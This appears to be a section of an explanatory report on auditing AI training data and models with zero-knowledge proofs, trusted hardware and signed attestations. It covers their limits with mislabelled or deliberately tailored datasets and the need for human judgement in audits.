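Zero-knowledge proofs can verify many other measurements. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit. The developer commits to its data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. A user can then request any calculation on the two, such as a search for copyrighted works, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. Audits cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a developer prove that it trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint.

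HOLMES, which Chang and colleagues presented in 2023, is for organisations that want to train a model together on private data. According to Duddu and colleagues, it combines secure computation and zero-knowledge proofs with statistical tests of data quality. These tests compare distributions, for example by their means and standard deviations. If three hospitals' patients average 45 years of age and a fourth's average 70, such a test could flag the difference without revealing any patient's record. The hospitals would still have to find out whether the fourth has made an error or treats older people, whose data may be very important for training the model.

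Trusted hardware offers a cheaper route. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, run the measuring program inside an isolated part of a processor, which signs a statement that this program, given this input, produced this output. They call the results verifiable "property cards", by analogy with dataset cards. A verifier can combine several statements if the hashes in them match:

- Half the records in the dataset with hash H are of women.
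- Training on the dataset with hash H produced model M.
- An outside certifier confirms that the dataset with hash H came from a certain hospital.

The processor can sign the first two because a program can compute them. The same program can also measure labels, test scores or anything else software can calculate. No program can compute where records came from, so the last statement needs a certifier whom the verifier trusts. The researchers expect little extra overhead for developers who already use such hardware, and any number of verifiers can check the same signature. But everybody has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. Duddu and colleagues had ruled out this hardware for their earlier system because attackers can sometimes extract secrets from it by observing how it runs.

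Organisations could also use signed statements to decide which files to accept. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that checks claims about a model's data, code and tests before anyone uses the model, and holds back files whose evidence is incomplete. They have not yet reported results, and they caution that integrity checks alone can't rule out hidden harmful behaviour.

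### Wrong labels and corpora built to pass

A proof that 50% of records say "female" is a proof about a column in a file. Suppose 10% of the entries in that column are wrong. If people of both sexes are equally likely to have a wrong entry, then:

recorded share = 0.9 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

The errors may also all go in one direction, which gives the widest range of possible true shares.

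| Recorded (and proved) share | True share if errors affect both groups equally | Possible range of true shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 30% | 25% | 20% to 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% to 20% |

When a group's true share is 50%, equal error rates cancel out. In the last row, a supplier could truthfully prove that 10% of its records are labeled as belonging to a minority group when the corpus contains nobody from that group and all of those labels are wrong. The cryptography would work perfectly in every row. An auditor who has measured the error rates could correct for them, and the supplier could then prove the corrected figure, but measuring them requires someone to check a sample of entries against the people they describe.

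Deliberate errors may be just as hard to detect. The X-ray dataset records a patient's sex in the accompanying information, not in the image that the model trains on. A supplier could apparently rewrite the sex column without changing the finished model, so even the compute-intensive training check would pass. The census models did train on the sex column, so a false entry there would generally change the model.

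A supplier who knows the test can also build a corpus to pass it. With records of 800 men and 200 women, a supplier could add three copies of each woman's record and prove that the dataset is 50% female, though it would still contain only 200 women. Requiring proof that no two records have the same hash would catch exact copies, but not copies with one digit changed. Somebody also had to choose sex as the property to test and 50% as the target, and a clinic whose patients are mostly women might need a different figure. As with the invented Koreans, every total could be right while the combinations are wrong. Duddu and colleagues treat balanced data as a prerequisite for a fair model, not as proof that a model is fair.

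This kind of tailoring is harder when the auditor chooses the test after the developer has committed to the model or data. Liang and colleagues' protocol requires this order for models, and ZkAudit allows it for data by letting users request measurements after the commitment. A supplier who doesn't know whether the auditor will count women, duplicates or women over 60 has to prepare for all of them, and the easiest way may be to collect better data.

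Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning. If the committed dataset contains poisoned documents, a proof of training shows that the model was trained on them as declared.

### Taking an audit to people who can't see the data

Many of the measurements that fitness depends on require human judgement, which cryptography can't supply. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that, in a standard model of cryptography, no zero-knowledge proof system covers every calculation that depends on an outside source such as human judgement or a physical experiment. They also show that such a system becomes possible if the source signs each answer.

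This suggests a practical audit for the hospital. It commits to its corpus, and random numbers published afterwards determine which 500 scans an independent radiologist will recheck. The radiologist examines them on the hospital's premises and signs each verdict. The hospital then uses the signed verdicts and the commitment to prove that the radiologist disagreed with 2% of the labels. Buyers abroad can check the proof without seeing a scan, and they know the hospital didn't pick the easy ones. Without the cryptography, they would have to trust the hospital's account of the audit or get access to patients' records.

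A benchmark's makers could send their unpublished questions to trusted hardware that holds a developer's corpus, run a search for paraphrases there, and receive only the number of matches. Neither side would see the other's data.

These methods are only as useful as the measurement they certify. Buyers anywhere can rely on the radiologist's knowledge if the radiologist knows the disease well, but a radiologist who shares the original annotators' misunderstanding will produce a wrong error rate, and the proof buyers receive will still be valid.
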